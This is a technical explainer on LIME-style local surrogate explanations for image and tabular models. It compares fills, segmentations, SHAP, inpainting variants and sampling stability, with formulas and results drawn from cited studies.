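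Larger units don't always improve the fit either. If the segmentation merged the body with the snow, the unweighted weights would be 0.55 for the head and 0.24 for the rest, and the surrogate would still be off by 0.025 on every mask. Merging removes the error only if the parts that interact end up together. Merging the head and the body loses nothing if the question is whether the network used the dog or the snow. Finding out whether the head matters more than the body requires keeping them apart and either accepting the error or using a surrogate that can represent interactions. Ribeiro and colleagues allow decision trees as surrogates, and a tree with eight endpoints would reproduce this network exactly.

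### How LIME relates to SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the same prediction among the same parts by a different rule. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a base value plus one contribution for each unit present. All of them can be described using a mapping from masks back to inputs. For images, this can be LIME's mapping, which keeps the super-pixels marked as present and replaces the others with a fill.

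SHAP measures each unit's contribution by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This is the unit's average effect on the output over all possible orders of uncovering the units. In half of the orders, the head appears before the body and adds 0.50. In the other half, it appears after the body and adds 0.60, so its Shapley value is 0.55. The body's is 0.20 and the snow's is 0.04. These values equal the weights from the unweighted fit above, but SHAP adds them to the network's output for the fully covered picture, 0.05, so the total is exactly 0.84.

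Lundberg and Lee call this exact total local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only contributions of this additive form that also satisfy two more conditions. Units that are missing from the original input must get zero. And if a model changes so that a unit's effect grows or stays the same whatever else is visible, its contribution must not fall. LIME's usual kernel and penalty don't guarantee local accuracy or the condition on growing effects. To obtain Shapley values from LIME's regression, one removes the penalty and uses the kernel

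$$\pi(z') = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d - |z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of visible units and $\binom{d}{|z'|}$ is the number of masks with that many visible. This version is called Kernel SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, accordingly treats it as a special case of LIME.

LIME's kernel gives a masked image steadily less weight as more segments are hidden, while the Shapley kernel gives the most weight to images with very few or nearly all segments visible. For a photograph with 11 segments, the Shapley weight is 0.091 when one or ten segments are visible and only 0.0007 when five are. It is infinite for the original photograph and for the fully covered one, so the surrogate must match the network exactly on both.

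The exact match on those two pictures causes larger errors on others. With only the head visible, the SHAP values add up to 0.60, whereas the network gives 0.55. Over all eight masks, SHAP's sum of squared errors is twice that of the unweighted fit. SHAP is better when the contributions need to add up to the prediction. A fit that minimises the error on pictures with missing parts makes more sense for predicting how the network responds to them. Neither kernel can separate the head's contribution from the body's if the segmentation has merged them.

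In principle, SHAP averages the model's output over all the values that the hidden features might have, given the visible ones, instead of filling them in once. Lundberg and Lee reduce this to a single replacement by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear, but neighbouring patches of a photograph are rarely independent.

### What the weights settle on

LIME's masks are random, so two runs on the same photograph give different weights. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the weights nevertheless approach fixed values as the number of masks grows. Take any model with bounded outputs, a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a small probability of failure $\eta$. There is a fixed list of weights $\beta$ such that LIME's weights, without the ridge penalty, lie within $\epsilon$ of $\beta$ with probability at least $1 - \eta$, provided that the number of masks exceeds a threshold proportional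 to

$$\epsilon^{-2}\, d^{7}\, e^{4/\nu^2} \log\frac{8d}{\eta}.$$

At the default width of 0.25, the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$ alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that 1,000 masks are enough, and Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that their bound is poor when there are many super-pixels or the kernel is narrow. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that a limit exists, which they can then calculate for simple models.

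The limit has an easy form when the kernel is so wide that all masks count equally:

$$\beta_j = 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z'_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big).$$

This is twice the difference between the average output when super-pixel $j$ is visible and the average output overall. In the dog example, the network's average output is 0.695 with the head visible and 0.42 over all eight masks, which gives $2 \times 0.275 = 0.55$ again.

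Garreau and Mardaoui also calculated the limit for a shape detector, a model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies inside one super-pixel, that super-pixel gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape is spread over $p$ super-pixels, each of them gets about $1/2^{p-1}$ when the kernel is wide. Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed these values on an image of a handwritten digit, with 1,000 masks, black fill and five runs for each case. Similarly, the interaction term $0.10hb$ in the dog example is nonzero only when both parts are present, so each part gets half of 0.10, which raises the head's weight from 0.50 to 0.55.

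They consider the result reassuring because the relevant super-pixels get equal weights and the irrelevant ones get zero. But the total weight shrinks quickly as the shape spreads over more super-pixels. It is 1 for two super-pixels, 0.5 for four and about 0.02 for ten, even though the model's output still depends entirely on the shape. Shapley values would be 0.1 for each of the ten. A low LIME weight may therefore mean that a super-pixel matters little, or that the output depends on it together with many others. If even a small part of the shape falls in a second super-pixel, the weight of the first halves.

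For a linear model with a coefficient $\lambda_u$ for each pixel value $x_u$, the limit is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u),$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in super-pixel $j$. The kernel's width makes no difference here. With black fill, $\bar{x}_u$ is zero, and the weight is just the sum of coefficients times pixel values. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's tests, a super-pixel in a part of the image where the coefficients were high got a weight of zero because all its pixels were black.

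A neural network isn't linear, but if its output changes smoothly, one can replace each $\lambda_u$ with the average gradient along the path from the filled image to the photograph. The formula then becomes the sum of integrated gradients over the super-pixel, with the filled image as the baseline. LIME's weights resemble this sum, which is surprising because LIME never uses a gradient.

Garreau and Mardaoui tested the resemblance by comparing the five super-pixels that each method ranked highest. They scored the overlap by dividing the number of super-pixels on both lists by the number on at least one. A random choice would score about 0.05. On 1,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, a network with one hidden layer scored 0.99, and the deepest of three convolutional networks scored 0.71. On 1,000 ordinary photographs, MobileNetV2 scored 0.43 and Inception v3 scored 0.35, which corresponds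 to two or three shared super-pixels out of five. The two methods' weights differed considerably.

LIME's weights closely resemble the summed gradients for small networks, but only loosely for the networks people usually want to explain. The resemblance disappears for random forests, whose outputs change in jumps, so their gradient is zero everywhere while LIME's weights need not be. The summed gradients take less computation, with 20 gradient calculations instead of 1,000 queries, but Garreau and Mardaoui did not test whether they make good explanations.

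### Scoring the pixels before grouping them

Some methods use this sum as all or part of the explanation. They first attribute the output to individual pixels, in the original domain, and then group the pixels into regions.

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) found in *XRAI* that integrated gradients can be unreliable for single pixels. They tested functions of two pixels that equal 1 when both have a brightness of 127 and stay below 0.5 at every other point on a grid. Both pixels matter equally at the peak, yet integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them an attribution of zero. The path from the baseline to the peak crosses distant areas, where the function's random behaviour affects how the attribution is divided between the two pixels. The sum of the two attributions is more stable because it must equal the total change in the output.

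XRAI calculates integrated gradients twice, from a black and from a white baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of brightness $v$ is $v$ away from black and $1 - v$ away from white. The two distances always add up to 1, which corrects the bias against dark pixels that a black baseline alone creates. XRAI also segments the image six times at different scales, to avoid depending on a single segmentation, and widens each segment by five pixels to include its edges. It then ranks regions by adding segments one at a time, always choosing the one with the most attribution per unit of area. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the top 3% of the area shows one bird and the top 10% shows both.

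Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that if adding a dog to a picture of a cat lowers the "cat" score from 1.0 to 0.6, the attributions of the dog's pixels should add up to −0.4. But integrated gradients guarantee that the attributions add up to the change in score only for the whole picture. If the formula for the three-part photograph also holds while the parts fade in gradually, integrated gradients give the head 0.55, although covering the head lowers the output by 0.60.

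XRAI was tested by blurring photographs, sharpening the highest-ranked regions first, and measuring how quickly the network regained its original probability. With an Inception network, XRAI scored 0.720, integrated gradients from a black baseline scored 0.530, and a random order scored 0.278. Grad-CAM, which finds coarse regions from a late layer of the network, scored 0.703 and did slightly better than XRAI on another network, ResNet50. The comparison didn't include LIME.

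In *SWAG*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues compared their method with LIME. SWAG divides an image into about 300 super-pixels and gives each one the average size of the gradients inside it. A second version forms the super-pixels from the gradients instead of the colours, so that their borders separate pixels that are important to the network from those that aren't. To test an explanation, they blacked out pixels in order of importance and tracked the network's probability. A lower score means the probability fell faster.

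| Method | Deletion score, VGG16 | Deletion score, ResNet50 | Seconds per image, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.105 | 0.125 | 4.76 |
| XRAI | 0.105 | 0.137 | 30.57 |
| SWAG, super-pixels from colours | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.18 |
| SWAG, super-pixels from gradients | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| Gradients of single pixels, without grouping | 0.051 | 0.074 | not reported |

These scores are for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. SWAG also did better than LIME on most of the other datasets, but LIME had the best score of any region method for ResNet50 on photographs of dogs. Hartley and colleagues think this is because LIME's larger super-pixels matched the dogs' heads, whereas SWAG picked out eyes and mouths.

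The ungrouped gradients have the best scores in the table, so grouping loses some precision, but a different test reversed that order. Hartley and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from every image in a dataset of bird photographs, trained new networks on what was left, and measured their accuracy. Lower scores are again better, and single-pixel gradients scored 0.231, LIME 0.210 and SWAG 0.173. The researchers suggest that the gradients are too precise for this purpose. Presumably the pixels around the removed ones still contain much of the same information, and a new network can learn to use it, whereas removing a whole region leaves less to learn from.

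Hartley and colleagues also gave LIME the gradient-based super-pixels and left the rest of its procedure unchanged. Its deletion score on ResNet50 improved from 0.126 to 0.099. The choice of super-pixels therefore affects how well LIME does by this measure, even when the weights are calculated the same way. But super-pixels based on gradients may not match anything a person would recognise, and the researchers used automatic measures instead of asking people.

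XRAI and SWAG need the network's gradients, while LIME only needs to query the model. LIME's negative weights can show that a region counts against a label, but SWAG can't show this because it uses the absolute values of the gradients. XRAI and SWAG score pixels before regions, so a reader who doubts a region's total can look up which pixels produced it, whereas LIME has no pixel scores to check.

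### What super-pixels can't express

Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits of LIME. First, a linear surrogate may not fit a model that is strongly non-linear even close to the photograph. They suggest measuring the surrogate's error on the sampled pictures and showing it to the user, which would reveal a poor fit. Second, LIME is limited when a prediction depends on a property of the whole image, such as the sepia tone mentioned earlier.

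Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear models gives the weights LIME would report in such a case. Suppose a model's "retro" score is proportional to how much red exceeds blue, averaged over all pixels, and a sepia photograph scores 0.8. Filling a super-pixel with its mean colour leaves its average tint unchanged, so the score stays the same and every weight is zero. Grey fill removes the tint. If the tint is even, a super-pixel that covers a quarter of the photograph then gets a weight of 0.2 and one that covers a tenth gets 0.08, so the largest super-pixel looks the most important, whatever it contains.

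The surrogate fits perfectly with either fill, so the error measure that Ribeiro and colleagues propose would not reveal the problem. A suspicious user might notice that the weights are all zero or that they vary with the segments' areas. A proper explanation of the model would need "sepia tone" as a separate unit, which LIME could switch off by restoring the photograph's normal colours.

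## How much do segmentation and fill change a super-pixel explanation?

A text classifier accepts sentences of different lengths, so it can process a sentence with a word deleted. An image network needs a value for every pixel, and no value marks a pixel as missing, so a region of a photograph can't be deleted in the same way. Zero, for example, is black in an ordinary image file and medium grey in the rescaled values that many networks take as input.

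LIME therefore always replaces a region of the photograph rather than removing it, and the region's weight depends on both the region and the fill. Sokol and Flach point out that reading the weight as the effect of removal assumes that the fill has no effect of its own on the network's prediction. A blue fill, for example, could count as evidence for sky or water.

In *POMELO*, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) found a case where this assumption fails. They trained a network to sort portraits of celebrities by hair colour. When they covered random segments with black, the network's answers shifted strongly towards "black hair". A LIME weight for "blond" would therefore combine the effect of losing blond hair with the effect of adding black patches that favour another label.

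### Eleven fills and six segmentations

To compare fills, Sokol and Flach took square photographs from ImageNet and divided them into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 regions with SLIC, an algorithm that clusters pixels by colour. They increased the number of hidden regions one at a time from none to all, with 100 random choices of regions at each step. For each altered picture, they recorded the squared difference between Inception v3's probabilities for the original top label before and after the change. A small difference means the network could still recognise the picture, so the fill had hidden little.

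They tried eleven fills. Six were fixed colours: black, white, red, green, blue and pink. Four used random colours and differed in whether all regions shared one colour and how often the colours changed. The last was LIME's default, each region's mean colour.

Mean colour hid less than any other fill, and its disadvantage grew with the number of regions. The other ten fills gave nearly the same results as each other, however finely SLIC divided the picture. Fills that gave each region its own random colour hid slightly less than single-colour fills because the borders between regions stayed visible, but the average difference was negligible.

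Filling a region with its mean colour hides less when the region is small, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Suppose four pixels in a row have brightness 10, 20, 200 and 210. As one region, they have a mean of 110, and the fill changes every pixel by at least 90. As two regions, they have means of 15 and 205, and the fill changes every pixel by only 5. With dozens of regions, a "fully hidden" photograph, in which every region is filled, becomes a mosaic whose subject is often still recognisable. Blurred backgrounds are already nearly uniform, so mean colour may not hide them whatever the size of the regions.

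The dog photograph from the first section shows how large the effect can be. Sokol and Flach hid ten of its 11 segments and left one visible:

| Fill for the ten hidden segments | Probability of "Eskimo dog" | Drop from 84% |
|---|---|---|
| Each segment's mean colour | 78% | 6 points |
| A random colour for each segment | 56% | 28 points |
| Black | 15% | 69 points |

Filling ten segments with mean colour lowers the label's score by only 6 points, so a surrogate has almost no effect to divide among them. Filling them with black lowers it by 69 points. Someone who saw only the mean-colour result might conclude that the one visible segment was nearly enough for the network, when the other ten were still providing much of the evidence.

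The random colours also did worse on this photograph than one would expect from the averages. White and black performed almost identically across the whole experiment, but white would hide snow poorly. Sokol and Flach advise against mean colour and recommend testing the other fills on one's own data and model, if necessary picture by picture.

Their measure doesn't distinguish between a fill that lowers the probability by hiding evidence and one that disrupts the network's prediction in some other way. The squared difference is large in both cases. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, give an example with a photograph of a freight car. When they covered part of the car with a grey patch, the probability of "freight car" fell from 0.83 to 0.39. When they greyed out regions of the background and left the car visible,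 it fell to 0.003. The background can hardly contain more evidence of a freight car than the car does, so the larger drop probably has another cause.

Agarwal and Nguyen also checked how a network labelled 100,000 of LIME's greyed-out pictures. It labelled about a fifth of them "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom with grey-brown folds), because it was responding to the pattern of the masks. A mean-colour fill thus tends to understate how much a region matters, while a solid-colour fill can overstate it or attribute importance to the wrong region.

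### The husky, the wolf and the snow

The choice of fill also affects how much one can learn from LIME's best-known experiment. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether explanations would expose it. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

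The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

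Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and afterwards only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. Those 12 had also speculated about other patterns. The students were much more certain about the snow afterwards.

Sokol and Flach doubt the explanations in this study. If LIME replaces a patch of snow with its mean colour, the patch becomes off-white and still looks like snow. The classifier's output would barely change, so LIME would give the snow a weight near zero even if the classifier depended on it.

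The objection is right about the software's default fill, but it may not apply to the experiment, because the 2016 paper used grey, which removes the whiteness of snow. Even if the researchers used mean colour, that fill would leave the snow in place and make it look unimportant, yet nearly all the students noticed the snow when they saw the explanations. The training photographs and the 60 test predictions also show independently that the classifier used snow or something equally pale.

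Sokol and Flach's point is more worrying for someone who runs the default software on winter photographs and finds no weight on the snow, because they can't conclude that the network doesn't use the snow.

The study also had no control group, so some of the change could come from seeing the same ten photographs and answering the same questions twice. No student saw explanations of a good classifier, so the results don't show whether explanations lower trust only when they should. And the researchers had planted a single, simple flaw that almost half the students suspected before seeing any explanations. The experiment is still good evidence that super-pixels can help trained people notice a flaw of this kind. It is weaker evidence that they would reveal a flaw nobody had planted, and it doesn't test whether the sizes of LIME's weights are right.

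### Filling the gap with generated content

Researchers have tried to avoid artificial patches by using an inpainter, a network that fills gaps in photographs with plausible content. If LIME hides a bird on a branch, the inpainter should replace the bird with more branch and leaves.

Agarwal and Nguyen first tested how well filling a region removes an object. They cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and filled the holes in four ways. Inception v3 had labelled 92.3% of the original photographs correctly. It still labelled 26.4% correctly after blurring, 13.3% after grey fill, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after random noise. Blurred and grey holes keep the bird's outline, which may be enough to identify it. Noise hid the birds best by this measure, but it produces pictures unlike those in the training data.

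They then put an inpainter called DeepFill into LIME, left everything else unchanged, and named the result LIME-G. Its heatmaps located the main object in ImageNet images slightly better, lowering the error rate from 28.1% to 26.6%. This comparison is weak evidence about faithfulness, because if a network relied on background snow, a faithful heatmap would highlight the snow and be counted as an error.

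The deletion test that Hartley and colleagues used for SWAG is more informative. Lower scores are better, and LIME scored 0.136 on ImageNet while LIME-G scored 0.117. On Places365, a collection of scenes, LIME scored 0.192 and LIME-G 0.158. Ademi and colleagues found that each fill tends to do best in such tests when the test uses the same fill. This test blanks out pixels, which is closer to LIME's grey fill than to LIME-G's generated scenery, so it should have favoured LIME. LIME-G still scored better, which suggests a real but modest gain in faithfulness.

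*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) returned to the idea with a newer inpainter, LaMa. It begins with a photograph of a sticking plaster. LIME did not rank the plaster first with any of eight fixed fills, which included black, the mean colour of the whole image and the mean colour of neighbouring regions. The paper's own method, LILI, ranked it first, and the network's gradients also indicated that the plaster mattered. This is only one photograph, but it shows that choosing a better colour isn't always enough.

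Segmentation often leaves a thin rim of an object outside the super-pixel, and a good inpainter such as LaMa can use the rim to paint the object back. In one example, LILI hid three rose hips and LaMa restored them. The network's probability then stays high, so the rose hips look unimportant. LILI therefore widens each hidden region by a few pixels. With a margin of 8 pixels, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background.

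Lindl and colleagues compared the three versions of LIME on ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Fill | Distance from real photographs | Saliency score | Agreement between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Mean colour | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.64 to −1.74 | 0.723 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
| LILI | LaMa | 6.7 | −1.69 to −1.82 | 0.852 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

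The ranges cover margins from 0 to 8 pixels. The third column gives the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that an Inception network computes for altered and real photographs. A distance of zero would mean that the features' statistics match. By this measure, LILI's pictures were by far the most realistic, while LIME-G's were less realistic than those filled with plain mean colour, so a generated fill is not necessarily natural.

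To calculate the saliency score, the researchers crop the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-weighted super-pixels, enlarge the crop and show it to the network. If the crop covers a fraction $a$ of the photograph and the network gives the label a probability $p$, the score is

$$\log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log p.$$

Lower scores are better, and a small crop that the network still recognises gets a low score. LILI's best average, with a margin of 3 pixels, is 0.19 below LIME's, which is equivalent to a 17% smaller crop at the same probability. This gain is small compared with the variation between photographs, and it shrinks to 0.07 with a margin of 8 pixels. A crop that contains the whole dog can also score well even if LIME has ranked the dog's parts in the wrong order. LILI clearly makes the altered pictures look better, but this score is weak evidence that its weights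 are more faithful.

Inpainting might not solve the snow problem either. If LIME hides one patch of snow, an inpainter that matches the surroundings will probably fill it with more snow. The network's reliance on snow would then show up only in pictures where LIME hid nearly all the snow.

### Changing the whole picture

LIME hides regions at random, so it rarely hides all the parts of something large at once. Ademi and colleagues try to avoid this with POMELO, which changes the entire picture realistically. One version uses a normalising flow, a network that converts a picture into a list of numbers and can convert it back exactly. This version shifts the numbers partway towards random ones and converts the result back into a slightly different face. Another version uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with some randomness.

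After such a change, no segment is simply present or absent, so a mask of ones and zeros no longer works. POMELO instead gives each segment the value

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{how much the segment changed}}{\text{how much it could have changed}}.$$

If a pixel's brightness falls from 0.8 to 0.6, it has changed by 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so it gets the value 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. A linear surrogate then estimates how the network's probability depends on these values.

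Ademi and colleagues used a network's internal features to measure how unusual the altered portraits were. Real portraits scored 413, the flow's portraits 398, the diffusion model's 415 and those with mean-colour fill 423. Grey fill raised the score to 611 and black fill to 717, above the 640 for CIFAR-10 photographs, most of which don't show people.

Mean colour does well here for the wrong reason: it hardly changes the portraits. An unaltered portrait would be perfectly realistic but reveal nothing about the network. Ademi and colleagues therefore also require the altered pictures to be diverse, so that the network's output varies, and to stay close to the original. These aims conflict, and the researchers balanced them by choosing the settings by hand.

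POMELO's explanations overlapped more with hair regions that people had marked, especially with the flow. This makes them more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. If all blond people in the training data had blue eyes, the generator would change hair and eyes together, and POMELO would highlight both. If the network's probability were $0.8 \times \text{hair}$ and the hair and eye values always moved together, a surrogate with a ridge penalty would give each a weight of about 0.4, even though the eyes don't affect the network's output.

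Ademi and colleagues consider this useful for finding accidental correlations, and write that POMELO explains the model and the data together. It is a fault for someone who wants to know what the network itself uses. Covering only the eyes, even with an ugly grey patch, could show that the network doesn't need them. In deletion and insertion tests, the results depended so much on the fill used in the test that the researchers declined to draw firm conclusions, so there is no clear evidence yet that POMELO is more faithful than LIME. POMELO also needs a generator trained on similar pictures. Making 1,000 altered portraits took about 5 seconds with the flow, 35 with the diffusion model and 2 with simple fills.

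Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, used a method that needs less computation. To hide a region, they blurred it, added noise to it or changed its contrast, since real photographs often have such defects. LIME decides which altered pictures resemble the original by counting hidden regions. They replaced this count with a measure of how similar two pictures look to people.

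Kleinlein and colleagues explained 25 pictures and distorted copies of them, and compared each pair of explanations. With the new similarity measure, the two explanations were closer on average for every type of distortion. This makes the explanations more consistent, but it would make them more faithful only if the network also treated the original and the distorted copy alike, and a network may well use different evidence in a blurred photograph. In a separate test with only two features, they compared their surrogates with one trained on samples from the true distribution. The surrogates came closer to it as the sampling became more realistic. This supports the general idea, but nobody can sample from the true distribution of photographs in the same way.

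### Drawing better regions

The methods above mostly keep LIME's regions and change what happens inside them, but an automatic segmentation can put two objects into one super-pixel or cut one object into pieces. In *LIMEcraft*, Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) mention zebra stripes, partly covered objects and medical scans as difficult cases. Their software lets the user outline a region or upload a mask, such as a doctor's outline of a lesion. It then divides the inside and the outside into super-pixels separately, so no super-pixel crosses the outline.

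Drawn regions let a user test whether the network used the lesion or the skin around it. Regions that cross the lesion's border can't separate the two, just as a region that merged the head and body couldn't show which of them mattered. Even with drawn regions, the fill can make the surrogate's result misleading, and a user who doesn't suspect the snow may never outline it.

LIMEcraft also lets the user edit a region and see the new prediction. Hryniewska and colleagues tried this on a skin-lesion classifier with 64.6% accuracy. It gave one picture a 54.8% probability of being a melanocytic naevus, an ordinary mole. After they changed the lesion's colour, the classifier predicted a different harmless condition with 99.8% confidence. After they enlarged the lesion, it predicted melanoma with 52.9% confidence. When they removed the hairs from the original picture, the probability of a mole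 fell to 33.5%, and melanoma was again the top prediction.

Colour and shape can matter medically, but body hair shouldn't change a classifier's diagnosis from mole to melanoma. These edits test the classifier directly, without a surrogate that could misrepresent it, so the results are faithful for the pictures tested. They are harder to interpret when several things change together. One edit combined a shift, a rotation and a different skin colour, and the researchers suggest that the strong reaction to combined edits could point to bias. Testing whether skin colour was responsible would require changing it alone. Removing the hairs also required a fill, so that result could partly come from traces of the editing.

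Drawing regions by hand is too slow for thousands of photographs. Segmentation foundation models, such as Segment Anything, can outline objects in many kinds of pictures without new training. DSEG-LIME replaces LIME's usual segmentation with regions from such a model and arranges them in levels, so that a user can start with a whole dog and then divide it into parts. Lindl and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Aghakishiyeva and others that uses Segment Anything to outline objects in drone photographs and an image generator to remove or replace them. They note that the computation the system requires limits its use on large collections.

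Regions that match whole objects are easier to name, and they are less likely to leave a rim outside the mask that reveals the hidden object. Hiding an entire object also removes the evidence more thoroughly than hiding a random piece of it, which can make the explanation more faithful when the network relies on objects. When the network relies on something without an outline, such as fur texture or a colour cast, object borders only make the explanation look better. They may even make it more misleading, because a cleanly outlined dog suggests that the network recognises dogs as people do.

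### Why two runs can disagree

Even with a fixed segmentation and fill, LIME can rank the regions differently each time because it draws new random masks. Agarwal and Nguyen compared five runs with 500 masks each on 1,000 photographs and found that the heatmaps differed even when only the random seed changed. They traced part of the problem to grey fill. In one photograph of a dog, the network gave the right label a probability near zero whichever regions LIME had hidden. When the output barely changes, the surrogate can't learn which regions matter and mostly fits noise.

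LIME-G's pictures kept more of the dog recognisable, and the probability dropped mainly when the dog's eye was missing. Its heatmaps were more consistent than LIME's overall, but LIME's were more consistent on most photographs of birds and medium-sized objects. Lindl and colleagues found LIME more consistent on average. Over ten runs on each of 100 photographs, the agreement between LIME's rankings of the top ten regions was 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.723 for LIME-G.

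The two studies used different networks, numbers of masks and measures of agreement, but the fill may be the main reason their results conflict. Agarwal and Nguyen describe LIME as greying out regions, while Lindl and colleagues used mean colour. In Ademi and colleagues' tests on portraits, black gave the least stable explanations, and mean colour was roughly ten times as stable as most of the other fills. Generated fills add another source of variation, because an inpainter's output for one region depends on which other regions are hidden.

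High stability doesn't prove that an explanation is right. A fill that changed nothing would give every region a weight of zero in every run. Some of mean colour's stability may come from the same effect, since weights that are all close to zero can't differ by much.

The simplest remedy is to use more masks. Random error shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving the error takes four times as many queries to the network. Other remedies choose the masks more carefully. LIME's coin flips rarely produce lightly covered pictures, although these are often the ones the network still recognises. With 60 super-pixels and 1,000 masks, only about one run in fifteen would include any picture with 15 or fewer super-pixels hidden.

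Stratified sampling groups the possible masks by how many regions they hide and draws a set number from each group. If every group gets the same share, about a quarter of the pictures will have 15 or fewer hidden regions. The fit corrects for the changed proportions, so the weights still converge to LIME's usual values. This helps most for images like the greyed-out dog, where ordinary sampling produces hardly any pictures that receive a high probability from the model.

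GLIME, another variant of LIME, addresses a problem with narrow kernels. LIME draws masks at random, then discounts those far from the original picture. This is harmless at the default width, but at a width of 0.05, a picture with half its regions hidden counts about 0.00000004 times as much as the original. Almost all of the 1,000 pictures then have almost no effect on the fit, and the ridge penalty pulls the fitted weights towards zero. GLIME uses the kernel to draw the masks, so it picks nearby masks more often and counts every picture fully.

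Both methods reduce random error, so the explanation reflects more accurately how the network responds to the chosen regions and fill. They can't correct a bad choice of regions or fill. If snow filled with its mean colour still looks like snow, its weight will be misleadingly small, and better sampling will only make that weight more consistent.

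## What units suit tables and text?

LIME groups pixels because a single pixel means little to a reader. The columns of a table, such as a food's sugar content, often mean something already, and Sokol and Flach point out that an explanation for a table may not need new units. LIME usually creates them anyway because it measures the effect of switching something off, and a value such as 70 grams of sugar can't be switched off.

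### From numbers to ranges

The simplest switch compares exact values. Suppose a model predicts whether a food is unhealthy, and the product to be explained contains 70 g of sugar per 100 g. The mask entry for sugar is 1 for any product with exactly 70 g and 0 for all others, so a product with 69 g counts as "absent", as do products with 0 g and 100 g. Sokol and Flach, who use this example, note that people are more likely to think in terms such as "high sugar content".

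LIME converts numerical features in two steps. Discretisation cuts each feature into ranges, such as below 40 g, 40 to under 80 g, and 80 g or more. Binarisation then records 1 if a value falls in the same range as the explained case, and 0 otherwise. If the explained product is in the middle range, a product with 69 g becomes 1, while 0 g and 100 g both become 0, although one is below the range and the other above it.

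This loss of information can make a weight meaningless. Suppose the model's probability of "unhealthy" is 0.1 below 40 g of sugar, 0.5 between 40 g and 80 g, and 0.9 from 80 g upwards. With a single feature for the middle range, the surrogate's weight is the average prediction inside that range minus the average outside it. If half of the sampled products outside the range have less sugar and half have more, the outside average is 0.5 and the weight is zero, even though the model uses only sugar. If three quarters of them have less sugar, the weight is +0.2, and if three quarters have more, it is −0.2. The weight therefore changes with the sample even when the model and the ranges stay the same.

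LIME also has to choose values at random when it turns a mask back into a product for the model to classify, because each mask entry stands for many values. For a 0 in the sugar column, it picks one of the other ranges at random and then draws a number from it, for example from a bell curve fitted to the training data within that range. The same mask can therefore become a product with 5 g of sugar in one run and 95 g in the next, which changes the model's output from 0.1 to 0.9.

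Sokol and Flach suggest generating altered rows in the original features and converting them into masks afterwards. Each row then has one definite mask, so no random conversion is needed. However, the sampler has to be designed to produce varied rows around the explained case, which drawing masks does automatically. The surrogate also still receives the same value for 0 g and 100 g.

### What the weights depend on

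With two features, we can write the weights as an exact function of the sample. Suppose the features are sugar and fat. Of the sampled rows, $w_{11}$ have both values in the explained case's ranges, $w_{10}$ have only sugar in range, $w_{01}$ have only fat in range, and $w_{00}$ have neither. Let $\bar{y}_1$ be the model's average prediction over all rows with sugar in range, and $\bar{y}_2$ its average prediction over all rows with fat in range.

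Sokol and Flach derive the weights for ordinary least squares, which counts all rows equally. In the version without an intercept, the surrogate's average prediction must equal the model's over the rows with sugar in range, and again over the rows with fat in range. This gives two equations for the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

$$\theta_1 + r_1\theta_2 = \bar{y}_1, \qquad r_2\theta_1 + \theta_2 = \bar{y}_2,$$

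$$r_1 = \frac{w_{11}}{w_{11} + w_{10}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{w_{11}}{w_{11} + w_{01}}.$$

Here $r_1$ is the share of rows with sugar in range that also have fat in range, and $r_2$ is the share of rows with fat in range that also have sugar in range. Solving the equations gives

$$\theta_1 = \frac{\bar{y}_1 - r_1\bar{y}_2}{1 - r_1r_2}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{\bar{y}_2 - r_2\bar{y}_1}{1 - r_1r_2}.$$

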